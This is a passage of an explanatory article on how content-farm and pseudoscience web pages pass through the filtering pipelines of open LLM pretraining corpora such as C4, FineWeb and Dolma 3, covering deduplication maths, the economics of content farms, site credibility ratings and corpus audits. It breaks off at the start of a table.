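# Content farms and pseudoscience pages in the training text of language models

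## How web pages become training text

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, acquire most of their knowledge from text that their developers copied from the public web. Some of that text comes from content farms, sites that publish large volumes of cheaply produced articles to attract search traffic and advertising income. Some comes from pseudoscience pages, which present claims as scientific even though they lack evidence or contradict it. Developers discard most web text before they train a model, including some of this material. But the usual filters measure how a page is written, so they can keep well-written pages that make false claims.

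The training itself is simple to state. A program cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and training adjusts the model so that the token which does come next gets a higher probability. For a text of T tokens, the quantity to minimise is the average loss:

loss = −(1/T) · Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

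A model that guesses evenly among roughly 50,000 tokens has a loss of about 10.8. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) reduced the loss of a model with a billion parameters (adjustable numbers) to 3.37 on a small sample of web text, which is as good as an even guess among 29 tokens. The loss does not depend on whether the text is true. If a page contains the sentence "alkaline water cures arthritis", the loss falls as the model assigns a higher probability to "arthritis" after "alkaline water cures".

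This first and longest phase is pretraining, and its text is the pretraining corpus. Developers then fine-tune the model, training it further on much smaller sets of example conversations, preferred answers and problems with checkable solutions, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a model family pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then trained on only 100 billion in an intermediate stage.

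Most of what outsiders know about pretraining text comes from a handful of corpora whose makers published both the data and the recipe:

- C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, is Google's cleaned version of a single web crawl from 2019. It holds about 170 billion tokens of English.
- The Pile, which the research group EleutherAI released in 2020, mixes web text with books, scientific papers and code. General web pages make up only 18% of its roughly 340 billion tokens.
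- RefinedWeb comes from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and the company LightOn. Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023), in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, used it to argue that strictly filtered web text alone can match hand-picked collections. It has five trillion tokens, of which 600 billion are public.
- FineWeb, from the company Hugging Face, draws 15 trillion tokens from 96 crawls. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, also released FineWeb-Edu, the 1.3 trillion tokens of it that a classifier rated as educational.
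- DCLM is a testbed for comparing filters. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, a large team from universities and companies, published an almost raw pool of 240 trillion tokens and their own selection from it, DCLM-Baseline, with 3.8 trillion.
- Dolma 3 is the six-trillion-token mixture that the Allen Institute for AI assembled in 2025 for its Olmo 3 models.

### One page, step by step

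Take an invented page: a tidy 900-word article on the blog of a supplement shop, in fluent English, explaining that alkaline water cures arthritis.

To enter most open corpora, a page has to be in Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that a small Californian non-profit has been collecting since 2008 and gives away. Baack interviewed its director and main engineer in 2023 for *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*. The crawler ranks whole domains by harmonic centrality, a measure of how close a domain is to all the others through links. A domain one link away adds one to the score, a domain two links away adds a half, and so on. Domains with high scores are more likely to be visited and have more of their pages copied. The measure treats all domains alike, so a link from a hospital counts for no more than a link from a supplement shop. The staff say it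 avoids spam better than other centrality measures, and they intervene manually when the crawler gets stuck in a network of junk pages. Some sites block the crawler. Otherwise, Common Crawl leaves judgements about content to its users, arguing that someone measuring hate speech, for example, needs it to be in the archive.

Common Crawl stores the page as HTML, the code from which a browser builds the layout. An extraction program then pulls out the main text and drops menus, footers and advertisements. Li and colleagues found that models trained on text from either of two dedicated extractors averaged at least 2.5 points higher on a set of 22 tasks than models trained on the plain-text files that Common Crawl supplies. Extraction also removes much of what a human reader would use to judge the page, such as the shop's banner and the button for ordering the water, and leaves 900 words of confident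 prose. The RefinedWeb pipeline also deletes web addresses from the text. Gan, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared pipelines in *CORTEX* and found that none of the four established corpora they examined retains metadata such as the date of publication.

An address filter checks only the URL, usually before text extraction. RefinedWeb combined a blocklist of 4.6 million domains with a score for suspicious words in the address. Both were aimed at fraudulent and adult sites, so a supplement shop would probably pass. Language detection comes next. A small classifier uses short sequences of characters to estimate how likely the page is to be in English, and the filter removes the page if the estimate falls below a threshold (0.65 for RefinedWeb, a much stricter 0.99 for C4).

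Other filters apply simple rules about form. C4 keeps only lines that end in a punctuation mark and drops pages with fewer than five sentences. RefinedWeb's rules come largely from DeepMind's Gopher model, whose developers discarded documents that had under 50 or over 100,000 words, too many symbols per word, or too many repeated lines or phrases. For FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues developed rules more systematically. They computed over fifty statistics on a better and a worse sample of web text, looked for those that differed between the samples, and used them to create three new rules about punctuation, duplicated lines and very short lines.

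Such rules do catch junk. RefinedWeb's makers wanted to remove machine-generated spam made up of keyword lists and boilerplate, which is what the crudest content farms produce. The arthritis article stays because it has normal sentences of normal length. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) notes that these heuristics "do not judge the quality or content of a document".

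Removing duplicates is a comparison between pages. The common method, MinHash, estimates how much two documents overlap without comparing them word by word. In FineWeb's version, a program breaks each document into runs of five words, applies 112 hash functions (each turns every run into a number) and keeps the smallest number from each function. If two documents have a share s of their distinct runs in common, any one of these minimum values matches with probability s. The program arranges the values in 14 groups of eight and treats two documents as duplicates if all eight agree in at least one group. The chance of that is

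1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

which comes to about 77% when s is 0.75 and about 5% when s is 0.5. So a farm that posts one article on forty domains may end up with a single copy in the corpus, while a farm that rewrites the article heavily each time can keep most of its versions.

Deduplication can also lower the quality of training text. Penedo and colleagues at first removed duplicates across all 96 FineWeb crawls together, starting from the newest, which removed up to 90% of the text in the oldest crawls. They then trained one model on the text that remained from a 2013 crawl and another on the text removed from it. The model trained on the remaining text performed worse, and that text contained more advertisements and incoherent lists of keywords. A plausible reason is that good pages stay online and count as duplicates when they reappear in later crawls, while junk often appears only once. They settled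 on removing duplicates within each crawl separately.

Some pipelines stop at this point. RefinedWeb deliberately avoids learned quality filters because they might add bias. Other pipelines score each page by its resemblance to a reference corpus chosen to represent good writing, using either perplexity (how badly a small language model predicts the page) or a trained classifier. DCLM's classifier works from words and pairs of neighbouring words. Its examples of good text are question-and-answer data for training assistants and popular posts from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. Only the top-scoring 10% of pages are kept. A pseudoscience page that patiently explains, in plain words, how alkaline water soothes the joints might therefore score well.

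The last step is to mix the sources. Web pages make up 76.1% of Dolma 3, academic PDFs 13.6% and code 6.9%; most of the rest is mathematics, and Wikipedia accounts for 0.04%. Ettinger and colleagues chose the proportions by training many tiny models on different blends and fitting a formula that predicts test performance from the blend. They also used the quality score to set how often each web page appears. In their illustration, the lowest-scoring 40% of pages are removed and the top 5% appear seven times. A false page that gets a high score can therefore be repeated in the training text.

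None of these standard steps checks whether a claim is true. They use a page's address, surface form and word statistics, and by those measures "alkaline water cures arthritis" looks much like "alkaline water does not cure arthritis". Gan and colleagues list factual accuracy as not addressed in C4 and DCLM but as partially captured in FineWeb and in Nemotron-CC, a corpus from the chip company Nvidia. Their own pipeline is a partial exception that goes further than the others. Several large language models grade a sample of pages on a rubric that includes factual accuracy, and a much smaller model learns to imitate the grades and then grades the whole crawl. But accuracy is combined with causal reasoning and quality of expression in one overall grade, so good prose may offset a doubtful claim, and any mistake the grading models make about arthritis passes into the filter.

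### How much text survives

Mohri and colleagues applied several filters to a random Common Crawl sample of about 670 million tokens and counted what was left.

| Filter | Works from | Tokens kept |
|---|---|---|
| Stop words: at least two occurrences of words such as "the" and "of" | A list of eight common words | 50.4% |
| Repetition | Repeated lines, paragraphs and phrases | 45.3% |
| English only | Character sequences | 28.2% |
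| RefinedWeb rules | All of the above and similar rules | 13% |
| Full DCLM pipeline | The RefinedWeb rules, deduplication and a trained classifier | 2.1% |

The 2.1% figure is low largely because most of the crawl is not in English. Dividing the later rows by the English row gives a better idea of an English page's chances. The RefinedWeb rules keep about 46% of the English tokens, and the full DCLM pipeline keeps about 7%. Those are averages over everything from novels to broken menus, and a fluent article should do better than average on rules that target broken text.

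The number of documents shrinks in a similar way. For RefinedWeb, 48% of the original documents remained after language detection, 23% after the rules on form, and just over a tenth after deduplication. Dolma 3 began with 252.6 billion web documents. Simple rules and a language filter cut these to 38.8 billion, and deduplication cut them to 9.7 billion. The final mixture drew on 3.15 billion of those, about 1.2% of the starting number.

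Mohri and colleagues are sceptical of filtering in general, but they name one kind of text that could do harm, which is non-factual content that looks identical to high-quality content. They report finding no large amounts of it in Common Crawl, but a small share of a large corpus can still be a lot of text. If, for illustration, one token in a thousand of DCLM-Baseline came from pseudoscience pages, the corpus would contain 3.8 billion such tokens.

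### Open corpora and closed models

The companies behind the best-known models publish far less. According to Li and colleagues, the training sets of Llama, Mistral and Gemma are not public, although anyone can download the models. Penedo and colleagues describe curation strategies as "closely guarded trade secrets". Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI run their own crawlers, Baack notes, so even their raw material may differ from Common Crawl.

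The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the minimum. Providers that scrape the web must list the top 10% of domain names by size of content, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Compliance has been patchy. In late 2025, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found only very brief descriptions of the training data for OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3. In August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group, published *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, which also reports that the summaries from Google, Anthropic and Mistral were hard to find. AIAL's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.6 Terra and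 Gemini 3.6 Flash among the models for which the group could not find a summary.

Researchers can use open corpora to see what a published filter does to a given kind of page, and to train two models that differ only in their text. Closed developers probably encounter the same junk found in these corpora, since everyone draws on the same public web. But open corpora cannot show how much of it ended up in GPT-5 or Gemini 3. A closed laboratory may filter harder, license better text or write its own, and fine-tuning may later change which claims the model repeats. Even a complete EU summary would not settle most of this, because a list of scraped domains does not show which of their pages got past the filters.

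## What counts as a content farm or a pseudoscience page

A content farm is a business that publishes cheap text in bulk to earn advertising income from search traffic. A pseudoscience page is a single page whose author presents its main claims as science without the evidence to support them. A content farm may publish thousands of accurate pages about lawnmowers, none of which are pseudoscience. A supplement shop's article on alkaline water is a pseudoscience page, but the shop is not a content farm, because its income comes from selling the water. A retired engineer with a theory of magnetic healing may also write a pseudoscience page and earn nothing from it.

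Content farms and pseudoscience pages are easy to confuse with spam, which is text written to fool a machine or rob a reader, such as a list of keywords that pushes a page up the search results or a fake login page that collects passwords (phishing). A content farm, by contrast, needs people to stay long enough to see an advertisement. Fraud and falsehood also overlap less than one might expect. In *CRED-1*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) checked 2,672 websites with known credibility problems against Google's Safe Browsing service, which looks for malware and phishing, and found that it flagged two of them.

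Propaganda sites aim to influence what people believe, whether or not they make money, but they can use the same tools as content farms. The Star's *The quick, cheap, easy process of building an AI-generated disinformation website* (2024) describes how Jack Brewster, a journalist at the ratings company NewsGuard, spent about $105 and two days on an automated site that could publish dozens of false political stories a day. Such a site differs from a content farm only in its purpose, which outsiders often have to guess. NewsGuard (2026) had identified 3,006 "AI content farms" by March 2026, including 358 that it links to Storm-1516, a pro-Russian influence operation. If a content farm is defined as a site run for income, those 358 are propaganda sites instead, as are the sites of the pro-Russian Pravda network.

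"Machine-written" describes only how a text was produced. NewsGuard calls a site an AI content farm if AI produces a substantial part of its content, the site does not clearly disclose this, and an average reader would assume that humans wrote it. *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, the company's tracking page by Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues, adds a fourth condition, strong evidence that nobody exercises significant oversight. None of the four conditions concerns whether the content is true, and together they exclude farms with human writers, which for years were the usual kind.

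Satire contains falsehoods that the author expects readers to recognise, but the signs may be gone once a pipeline has reduced the page to bare text without its masthead. Honest error is harder to separate from pseudoscience, because a mistaken page also contradicts the evidence. It helps to require that the false claim be central to the page and that the author went against the evidence available at the time. This second requirement excludes a 1980 textbook that wrongly blamed stomach ulcers on stress, because it followed the medicine of its day.

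### Form and truth

Whether a page is well written and whether it is true are independent questions. Invented pages about arthritis can fill all four combinations:

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Well written | A hospital's clear explanation that no good evidence supports alkaline water for arthritis | The supplement shop's article |
| Badly written | A nurse's misspelt forum post that makes the same point as the hospital | A jumble of keywords and broken sentences promising an "arthritis cure water best price" |

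Most filters sort pages by row, whereas a reader with arthritis needs them sorted by column.

A content farm can publish in any of the four cells. In June 2024 a journalist at 404 Media paid $365.63 for a fully automated technology news site, which published 53 articles in one day. The articles were in perfect English and, as far as the journalist could tell, accurate. At least one was an uncredited copy of a story the journalist had published that day. By contrast, News 24, one of NewsGuard's example sites, ran a false story that Coca-Cola, which does not sponsor the Super Bowl, had threatened to drop its sponsorship of the event.

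Pages also don't divide neatly into true and false. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as Information Sources*, ran focus groups with ten public health professionals and ten members of the public, who judged chatbot answers about vaccines, opioid addiction and partner violence. The resulting list of faults includes omission, exaggeration and wrong priorities as well as falsehood. A web page can fail in the same ways. For example, an article might list five real properties of a herb but omit that it interferes with blood thinners, and checking the article sentence by sentence would not reveal the problem.

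### The business of a content farm

A farm's arithmetic is simple. If a page attracts V visits over its life, shows A advertisements per visit and earns p for each one, and if the article cost K, then

profit = V × A × p − K

The big farms of the 2000s tried to estimate how much an article would earn before it was written. Poynter (2009) described how Demand Media, the best known, used software to find out what people were searching for and what advertisers would pay to appear beside the answer. A passage quoted in Reason's *Where Can I Donate A Car In Dallas?* calls the resulting dollar estimate the topic's "lifetime value". The company had learned that "best" and "how to" in a title brought in money and that "history of" was "ad poison".

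CJR's *In Demand* (2010) is an essay by Nicholas Spangler, a laid-off newspaper reporter who spent forty hours writing for Demand. On most days a freelancer could choose from about 270,000 topics, such as how to set up a pony ride with no ponies, typically for $3 to $15 each. Some 10,000 freelance writers, video makers and copy editors produced more than 5,000 pieces a day. In September 2010 the company's own sites drew nearly 59 million visitors, compared with 33 million for the *New York Times*. Demand projected a return of $1.58 on each dollar it had spent on articles in the third quarter of 2008, though the company as a whole lost $22 million in 2009.

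In March 2026 the advertising-measurement firm DoubleVerify exposed a network of more than 200 sites, which it named AutoBait. Nagornov, Geles and Bader (2026), in *DV Exclusive*, report that each site looked like an independent lifestyle blog, but all carried the same AI-generated articles and images. The operators had left their prompts readable in the sites' code. According to Axios' *Fraudsters create 200+ AI slop websites in one operation* (2026), an article page cost them less than $2.25, and many of the articles made little sense. PPC Land adds that the articles were slideshows of up to 56 slides, each with room for eight banners and a generated picture that cost four cents. At that price 56 pictures cost $2.24, so if the $2.25 refers to the longest articles, the text cost about a cent.

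Suppose a visitor sees eight advertisements and each earns a tenth of a cent. An article that costs $15 then needs 1,875 visits to pay for itself, while a text that costs one cent needs two. At one cent, a site can profit from answering questions that almost nobody asks. A pretraining corpus takes only the text, so the one-cent figure is the relevant one.

Some operators buy traffic instead of waiting for search engines to send visitors. According to MediaPost, what the advertising trade calls "made for advertising" sites typically have many ads relative to content, banners that refresh rapidly, generic articles and a high share of bought traffic. Four trade groups agreed on a common definition that included low-quality content, but The Drum (2023) reported complaints that the groups had not clearly defined "low-quality".

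Advertisers have sharply cut their spending on sites labelled "made for advertising". ANA (2025), the US advertisers' association, found that these sites received 0.39% of automated ad spending among participants in its benchmark in the third quarter of 2025. ANA had put the median at 0.8% one quarter earlier and at 15% two years before that. Yet NewsGuard's count of AI content farms more than doubled in the year to March 2026 and was growing by 300 to 500 sites a month. Both trends can hold because the benchmark covers only its participants, a farm that gets free traffic from search may not be labelled "made for advertising", and a site with almost no costs can survive on very little revenue. A shrinking share of advertising money is therefore weak evidence that the web contains less of this text.

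### When a trusted address changes hands

Brown Brothers Media began in the early 2020s with a few sites, several of which the brothers Justin, Lachlan and Brendan Brown had founded. As the company automated, it bought more and more existing publications, from established news sites to hobbyist blogs, according to Harrison Dupré's *Here's Every Known Publication Owned by Brown Brothers Media* (2026).

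*How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026), an investigation for the magazine *Futurism*, describes how the company bought publications known for a particular kind of journalism, such as coverage of space travel or advice for parents, and then filled them with AI-generated articles, many thousands a month by the reporters' count. The company used fake writers and published invented first-hand accounts. In 2025 it boasted of more than 50 million page views a month across its network, which outsiders cannot easily check. Before AI, it had relied on gig workers in Vietnam, the Philippines and elsewhere in Southeast Asia, according to A.V. Club's *Read This*, so the switch to AI changed the cost of an existing business. The founder of *VegOut*, one of the acquired sites, had run it for about ten years before selling it, and complained that the buyers had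 made it "just another AI-written content website".

Most of the traffic seemed to come from Google. Harrison Dupré and Christian (2026), in *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites*, found *VegOut*, *Silicon Canals* and *Space Daily* at the top of Google News's personalised tab, above real journalism. The company deleted large amounts of material once the reporters began asking questions. By 30 September 2026, two weeks after the investigation appeared, it had stopped publishing, at least temporarily.

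*Space Daily* kept its address throughout, so a corpus built from many years of crawls can hold both the old journalism and the new filler under one domain name. Deleting a page does not remove copies that a crawler has already made. Links from other sites also tend to remain after a site is sold, so a crawler that ranks domains by their links will probably keep ranking the site highly.

A content farm can also take over an established domain without buying an active business. Many AutoBait domains had held legitimate content until their owners let the registration lapse, and one was connected to a financial blogger who had died. WNYC Studios' *Meet the Serbian DJ Running an AI Clickbait Business* describes a similar case, that of *The Hairpin*, a well-known blog that ended up with a Serbian entrepreneur. A rating of any such domain is reliable only for the period in which someone checked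 it.

### How researchers label sites and pages

A whole crawl is too large for anyone to read, so researchers mostly rate sites and give each page its site's rating. *CrediBench* (Kondrup, Sabry and colleagues, 2026) uses one of the largest sets of expert ratings, which covers 11,520 domains and combines six sources, including media organisations and professional fact-checkers. The sources use different scales and assess different qualities, such as reliability, bias and transparency. Principal component analysis, a statistical method, finds the weighted sum of the six scores that varies most from site to site. That sum, on a scale from 0 to 1, becomes the site's rating and in effect captures what the raters have in common.

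Rating whole sites works reasonably well for a newspaper of consistent quality. But an accurate site may lose points in a combined score for being partisan or secretive about its owners, and a false article in a good newspaper gets the newspaper's rating. The larger problem is that most sites have no rating. A monthly CrediBench snapshot contains 45 to 51 million domains, and the experts have rated roughly one in 4,000 of them. The ratings cover news sources, so they are unlikely to include a supplement shop's blog.

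CRED-1 merges two public lists of problem sites, with 825 and 2,040 domains, of which 193 appear in both. Each domain gets a category score c: 0 for fake, 0.1 for conspiracy, 0.2 for unreliable, 0.3 for satire, 0.5 for mixed and 1 for reliable. The overall score is

S = 0.50c + 0.15i + 0.15f + 0.05p + 0.05a + m·c

Here i is the score from one of the source lists, f reflects how many of the site's claims fact-checkers have reviewed, p is the site's popularity and a is the age of its domain. If a signal is missing, its weight goes to m, and so back to the category.

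The formula oddly adds about 0.12 to the score of a "fake" site with one reviewed claim but nothing to that of a "fake" site that no fact-checker has looked at. This is because f is 0.82 for one reviewed claim and falls towards zero at around fifty. Loth and colleagues have fact-check data for only 67 domains. Age also raises the score, up to 20 years, so anyone who buys an old domain gets those points too. Yet the median site on the list is already 14 years old, and Loth and colleagues themselves conclude that age is a poor guide to misinformation.

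CRED-1's categories also cause difficulty. It puts "junk science" into "unreliable" together with clickbait, hate and rumour, so a homeopathy site and a celebrity-gossip farm can carry the same label. It also scores satire below sites of mixed reliability. The list contains almost nothing but problem sites, so a domain's absence means that its reliability is unknown, but a careless user could easily take it to mean that the site is fine.

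CrediBench tries to predict ratings for sites that no expert has seen. Kondrup and colleagues build a monthly map of the web from Common Crawl, with domains as points and over a billion links between them. A neural network gives each domain a list of numbers and repeatedly mixes in those of its neighbours. After three rounds the list reflects sites up to three links away. A second model turns samples of each site's text into numbers, and a small network predicts the expert rating from both. These are the average errors for December 2024, on the scale from 0 to 1:

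| Prediction from | Average error |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the same score for every site) | 0.167 |
| The domain name, judged by GPT-5-mini | 0.162 |
| Links | 0.128 |
| Text | 0.118 |
| Links and text | 0.111 |
| Links and text over three months | 0.107 |

Links carry information about credibility, but the best version's error is only about 36% lower than that of a constant guess, and its worst single miss was 0.515, half the scale. Links also become outdated quickly. A links-only model trained on October's map for the simpler task of sorting sites into credible and not credible was right 73% of the time in October and 47.5% in November.

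That simpler task also has a labelling problem. Phishing lists supplied about 650,000 labels and misinformation lists fewer than 5,000. A model trained only on the misinformation labels scored 47.1% on the full test set, below the 53% it would have scored by giving every site the same answer. The headline accuracy of 85% therefore mostly measures how well the system detects fraud, and a pseudoscience site that doesn't steal passwords could easily pass as credible.

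GPT-5-mini's poor result in the table is from a test that gave it only site names. It gave no rating for 19% of 1,722 domains, nearly always because it had too little information about them. With web search, the unrated share fell to about 6%, but the average error fell only to 0.158. The language models that grade pages in the CORTEX pipeline read the page itself, and this is the only one of these methods that can separate two pages on the same site. But a model that reads only the page cannot detect an invented author or an invented first-hand account, which were the fabrications at Brown Brothers Media. It will also tend to pass any falsehood that it has learned as fact.

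### Hard cases

Spangler came close to writing the first of these, a fluent homeopathy guide with citations. Spangler's first assignment for Demand was an article on the medicinal uses of *Thuja occidentalis*, a conifer, written in three hours for $15 without talking to a doctor. Spangler relied mainly on one study, funded by a German drug maker that apparently dominated the market in homeopathic remedies from the plant, and calls the result "possibly wrong". A guide like this is a content farm's product whatever it claims. It is also a pseudoscience page if it tells readers that the remedy works, because the evidence as a whole, despite one sponsored study, shows no effect of homeopathy beyond placebo. A site full of harmless how-to articles would probably get a middling rating, and a language model might give the page credit for its references.

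A debunking page has to repeat the myth, but it doesn't count as a content farm or pseudoscience page, because what matters is what the page asserts. The NewsGuard tracker, for example, has a heading that repeats the claim that Apple's next phones will switch to a new charging port, and then explains that Apple announced no such thing. A rating of the whole site classifies such a page correctly if the site belongs to a fact-checker. A filter that looks for suspect phrases misclassifies it, and a language model that sees only the first few lines might too.

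An encyclopedia article on astrology is a similar case. It is not pseudoscience, because it reports what astrologers believe without endorsing it. An article that explains the doctrine at length but never mentions that astrology fails when researchers test it is harder to classify, even if every sentence is true. It falls outside the definition because it does not present the doctrine as science, but it has the fault that Zhou and colleagues call omission.

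Whether a page promoting a retracted paper's result counts as pseudoscience depends partly on when it was written. If the researchers made an honest mistake, the paper was ordinary science when it appeared. A page that still promotes the result after the retraction is pseudoscience, unless other evidence supports the claim. Journals also retract papers for plagiarism or breaches of ethics, so some retracted findings are true. Site-level methods cannot detect a retraction, because the journal's address does not change. If a crawler copied the paper before the retraction, the notice will also be missing from the text given to a language model.

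Finally, suppose a supplement maker pays a respected newspaper to run an article on alkaline water and joints. The newspaper is not a content farm, but the article is a pseudoscience page, and every site-level method would give it the newspaper's good score. Pages under one name can differ greatly. Adalytics' *Does Forbes operate “made for advertising” pages and transact mis-declared ad inventory?* found that a visitor to an article on one Forbes subdomain could see more than 200 advertisements in a single session, compared with three to ten on the normal site. The comparison was of advertising, not accuracy, but a single rating for Forbes would have covered both versions. A human reader of the newspaper article might notice the word "sponsored" above the headline. Text extraction may remove that word, and a language model would then have to assess the article by its claims alone.

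## How much of this text remains in published corpora

A filter can delete nearly all the pseudoscience in a crawl and still leave a corpus in which such pages are more common than before. This happens whenever it deletes other pages even faster. Suppose pages of some kind make up a share s of the crawl, and a filter keeps a fraction a of them (their retention rate) and a fraction b of all other pages. Their share of the remaining text is then

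share after filtering = s·a / (s·a + (1 − s)·b)

A filter can remove most pseudoscience pages from a crawl and still raise their share of what remains, if it removes other pages at a higher rate. In a hypothetical crawl of a billion pages, 0.5% are pseudoscience. A strict filter keeps 4% of the pseudoscience pages, which are mostly fluent prose, and 2% of the rest, which include broken menus and keyword lists. That leaves 200,000 of the 5 million pseudoscience pages and 19.9 million of the 995 million others, so the pseudoscience share rises from 0.5% to about 1%.

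The strict filter still reduces the amount of pseudoscience in training if the developer trains on the whole corpus exactly once. But developers generally choose the number of training tokens first and then look for enough text to reach it. If all pages are equally long, raising the share of pseudoscience pages from 0.5% to 1%, as the strict filter does, doubles the pseudoscience in a run of one trillion tokens from five billion tokens to ten billion.

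The formula becomes simpler with odds, meaning the number of pseudoscience pages divided by the number of other pages:

odds after = odds before × a/b

So only the ratio of the two retention rates affects the share. A lax filter that keeps 40% of the pseudoscience and 20% of the rest raises the share as much as the strict one. The ratios of successive filters multiply, so three filters that each favour fluent false pages by a factor of 1.3 together more than double the odds. The starting share s is measured in the crawl and may differ from the share on the web, partly because some sites block crawlers.

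### Retention rates in Dolma 3

Few studies measure how many pages of a particular kind remain after filtering. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) did this for pages with reader comments, running such pages from a late-2025 crawl through the published filters of Dolma 3.

| Filter | Share of incoming pages that pass | Share of the original pages left |
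|---|---|---|
| Rules on address, length, symbols and repetition | 28.8% | 28.8% |
| English only | 40.4% | 11.6% |
| Quality classifier | 47.1% | 5.5% |

Each filter works only on what the previous one kept, so the pass rates multiply. No single filter looks especially severe, but together they remove about 19 pages in 20. Deduplication made no further difference. These figures come from copies of the pages in which the researchers had replaced the comments with short test texts. With the original comments, 7.2% of the pages passed.

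Counts from Ettinger and colleagues give a rough value for b. Simple rules and a language filter left 15.4% of all the web documents that Dolma 3 began with. At about the same point in the chain, 11.6% of the comment pages were left, so a/b is about 0.75, and pages with comments seem to be kept a little less often in the early steps. The comparison is loose because Dolma 3 comes from earlier crawls. The method isn't specific to comments, so the same test could measure the retention rate of pseudoscience pages, given a few thousand that experts had labelled.

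Graf and colleagues also confirmed that text extraction removes automatically placed advertisements. These are the most obvious sign of a content farm, so anyone counting content farms in a finished corpus has to recognise them by their prose or web address.

### Sites, words and copies

The value of s is harder to find because most audits of published corpora have counted things a program can count without understanding the text, such as sites, listed words and identical pages.

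Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, rebuilt C4 from Google's scripts and compared it with the text that the scripts delete. The unfiltered crawl held 1.1 billion English pages with 1.4 trillion tokens. C4 kept a third of the pages (365 million) but only a ninth of the tokens (156 billion by their count), because its rules delete single lines as well as whole pages.

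One of these rules deletes any page that contains a word from a list of obscene terms. It accounts for 30 million of the lost pages and 42 billion of the lost tokens. Longer pages have more chances to include a listed word, and the pages it removed averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with about 430 for the pages that stayed.

Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the deleted pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were mainly about sex. Others covered science, medicine and health, or law and politics. A clinic's page about sexual health may well contain a listed word, but an article claiming that alkaline water cures arthritis probably doesn't. The rule could therefore remove sound health pages and leave almost all the pseudoscience, which would raise the share of pseudoscience among the health pages that remain.

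The rule also deleted pages in some dialects far more often than in others, though it makes no mention of dialect. Its designers presumably never considered this effect. Using a statistical model of dialects, Dodge and colleagues estimated that the rule deleted 42% of pages in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% in White-aligned English. A filter could easily delete true and false pages at different rates too, in either direction, and nobody would notice without measuring it.

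The audit also found machine-written text. Google's patent site is the largest source in C4, and more than a tenth of its patents come from offices that require applications in a language other than English. Machine translation probably produced much of that text. But the crawl dates from April 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT, so freelancers wrote most of whatever content-farm articles C4 contains.

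In 2023 *The Washington Post* obtained a list of all 15.7 million domains in C4 and ranked them by number of tokens. Two of its journalists explain the method in Storybench's *How The Washington Post uncovered the sources*. They merged the mobile and foreign-language versions of each site and categorized the sites using data from the analytics firm Similarweb, which covered about two thirds of the domains. Many of the rest had gone offline.

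Gizmodo's *Meta's AI Is Partially Trained on Breitbart and Russia Today, Study Finds* reports that Google Patents supplied 0.46% of all tokens and Wikipedia 0.19%. The Russian state outlet RT and the far-right news site Breitbart were both among the top 200 sites. The white-supremacist forum Stormfront ranked 27,505th and the message board 4chan 484,297th. The largest sources of science and health text were more reputable. According to Becker's Hospital Review, the top five were the journal sites of PLOS, Frontiers, Springer and Nature and the US government's biomedical database NCBI.

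But the *Post*'s journalists found that the 1,000 largest domains hold only 8% of the corpus's tokens. The remaining 92% comes to roughly 9,000 tokens per domain, or about twenty pages of average length. A supplement shop's blog would be among these smaller domains. If, for illustration, pseudoscience made up 0.1% of C4 and came from sites of that average size, it would be spread over some 17,000 sites, none of them near the top of the ranking. A site's rank also reflects only how much text it supplied, so the *Post*'s list can show that RT is in C4 but not which of RT's articles are false.

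In *What's in My Big Data?* (2024), Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues extended this kind of counting to ten corpora. They found duplicates by computing a short fingerprint from each document's text and looking for repeats. About half of the documents in RedPajama, an open imitation of the training data for Meta's first Llama model, were duplicates. C4 had no exact duplicates, because its makers had removed them. But changing a single comma changes the fingerprint, so this test misses articles that a content farm has rewritten even slightly.

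A second test, based on document length, found pages more like those of content farms. In natural text, the number of documents should change smoothly with length, with about as many documents of 2,000 characters as of 2,001. A sudden spike at one exact length suggests that a program filled in a template. Elazar and colleagues traced such spikes in C4 to near-identical pages from a telephone-directory site, each with a different number, and to large collections of pages that rearranged the same keywords, "likely crafted for SEO purposes" (search engine optimisation, or making pages rank high in search results). C4's filtering rules therefore missed some of the crudest pages of this kind. The test cannot measure the total amount of content-farm text, because a farm whose articles vary in length produces no spike.

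Elazar and colleagues also used an automatic classifier to detect toxic language, which it found in between 1% and 16.5% of documents, depending on the corpus. As in the two audits of C4, they did not check whether statements were true, so a calm, original article making false claims about alkaline water would count as neither toxic nor a duplicate.

### Pages that promote false beliefs

*Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) came nearest to counting pseudoscience. The Microsoft team took a million pages each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb and had OpenAI's GPT-4o label them for five kinds of harm. For each kind, GPT-4o labelled a page "safe", "topical" if it discussed the harmful thing neutrally, or "toxic" if it promoted it.

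One of the five categories, ideological harm, includes health disinformation and "pseudoscientific indoctrination", but it extends beyond science to political radicalisation. The researchers' example of a topical page is a BBC Earth article about why some people believe the Earth is flat, and their example of a toxic page is a Reddit thread that abuses conservatives.

| Share of pages | Common Crawl | C4 | FineWeb |
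|---|---|---|---|
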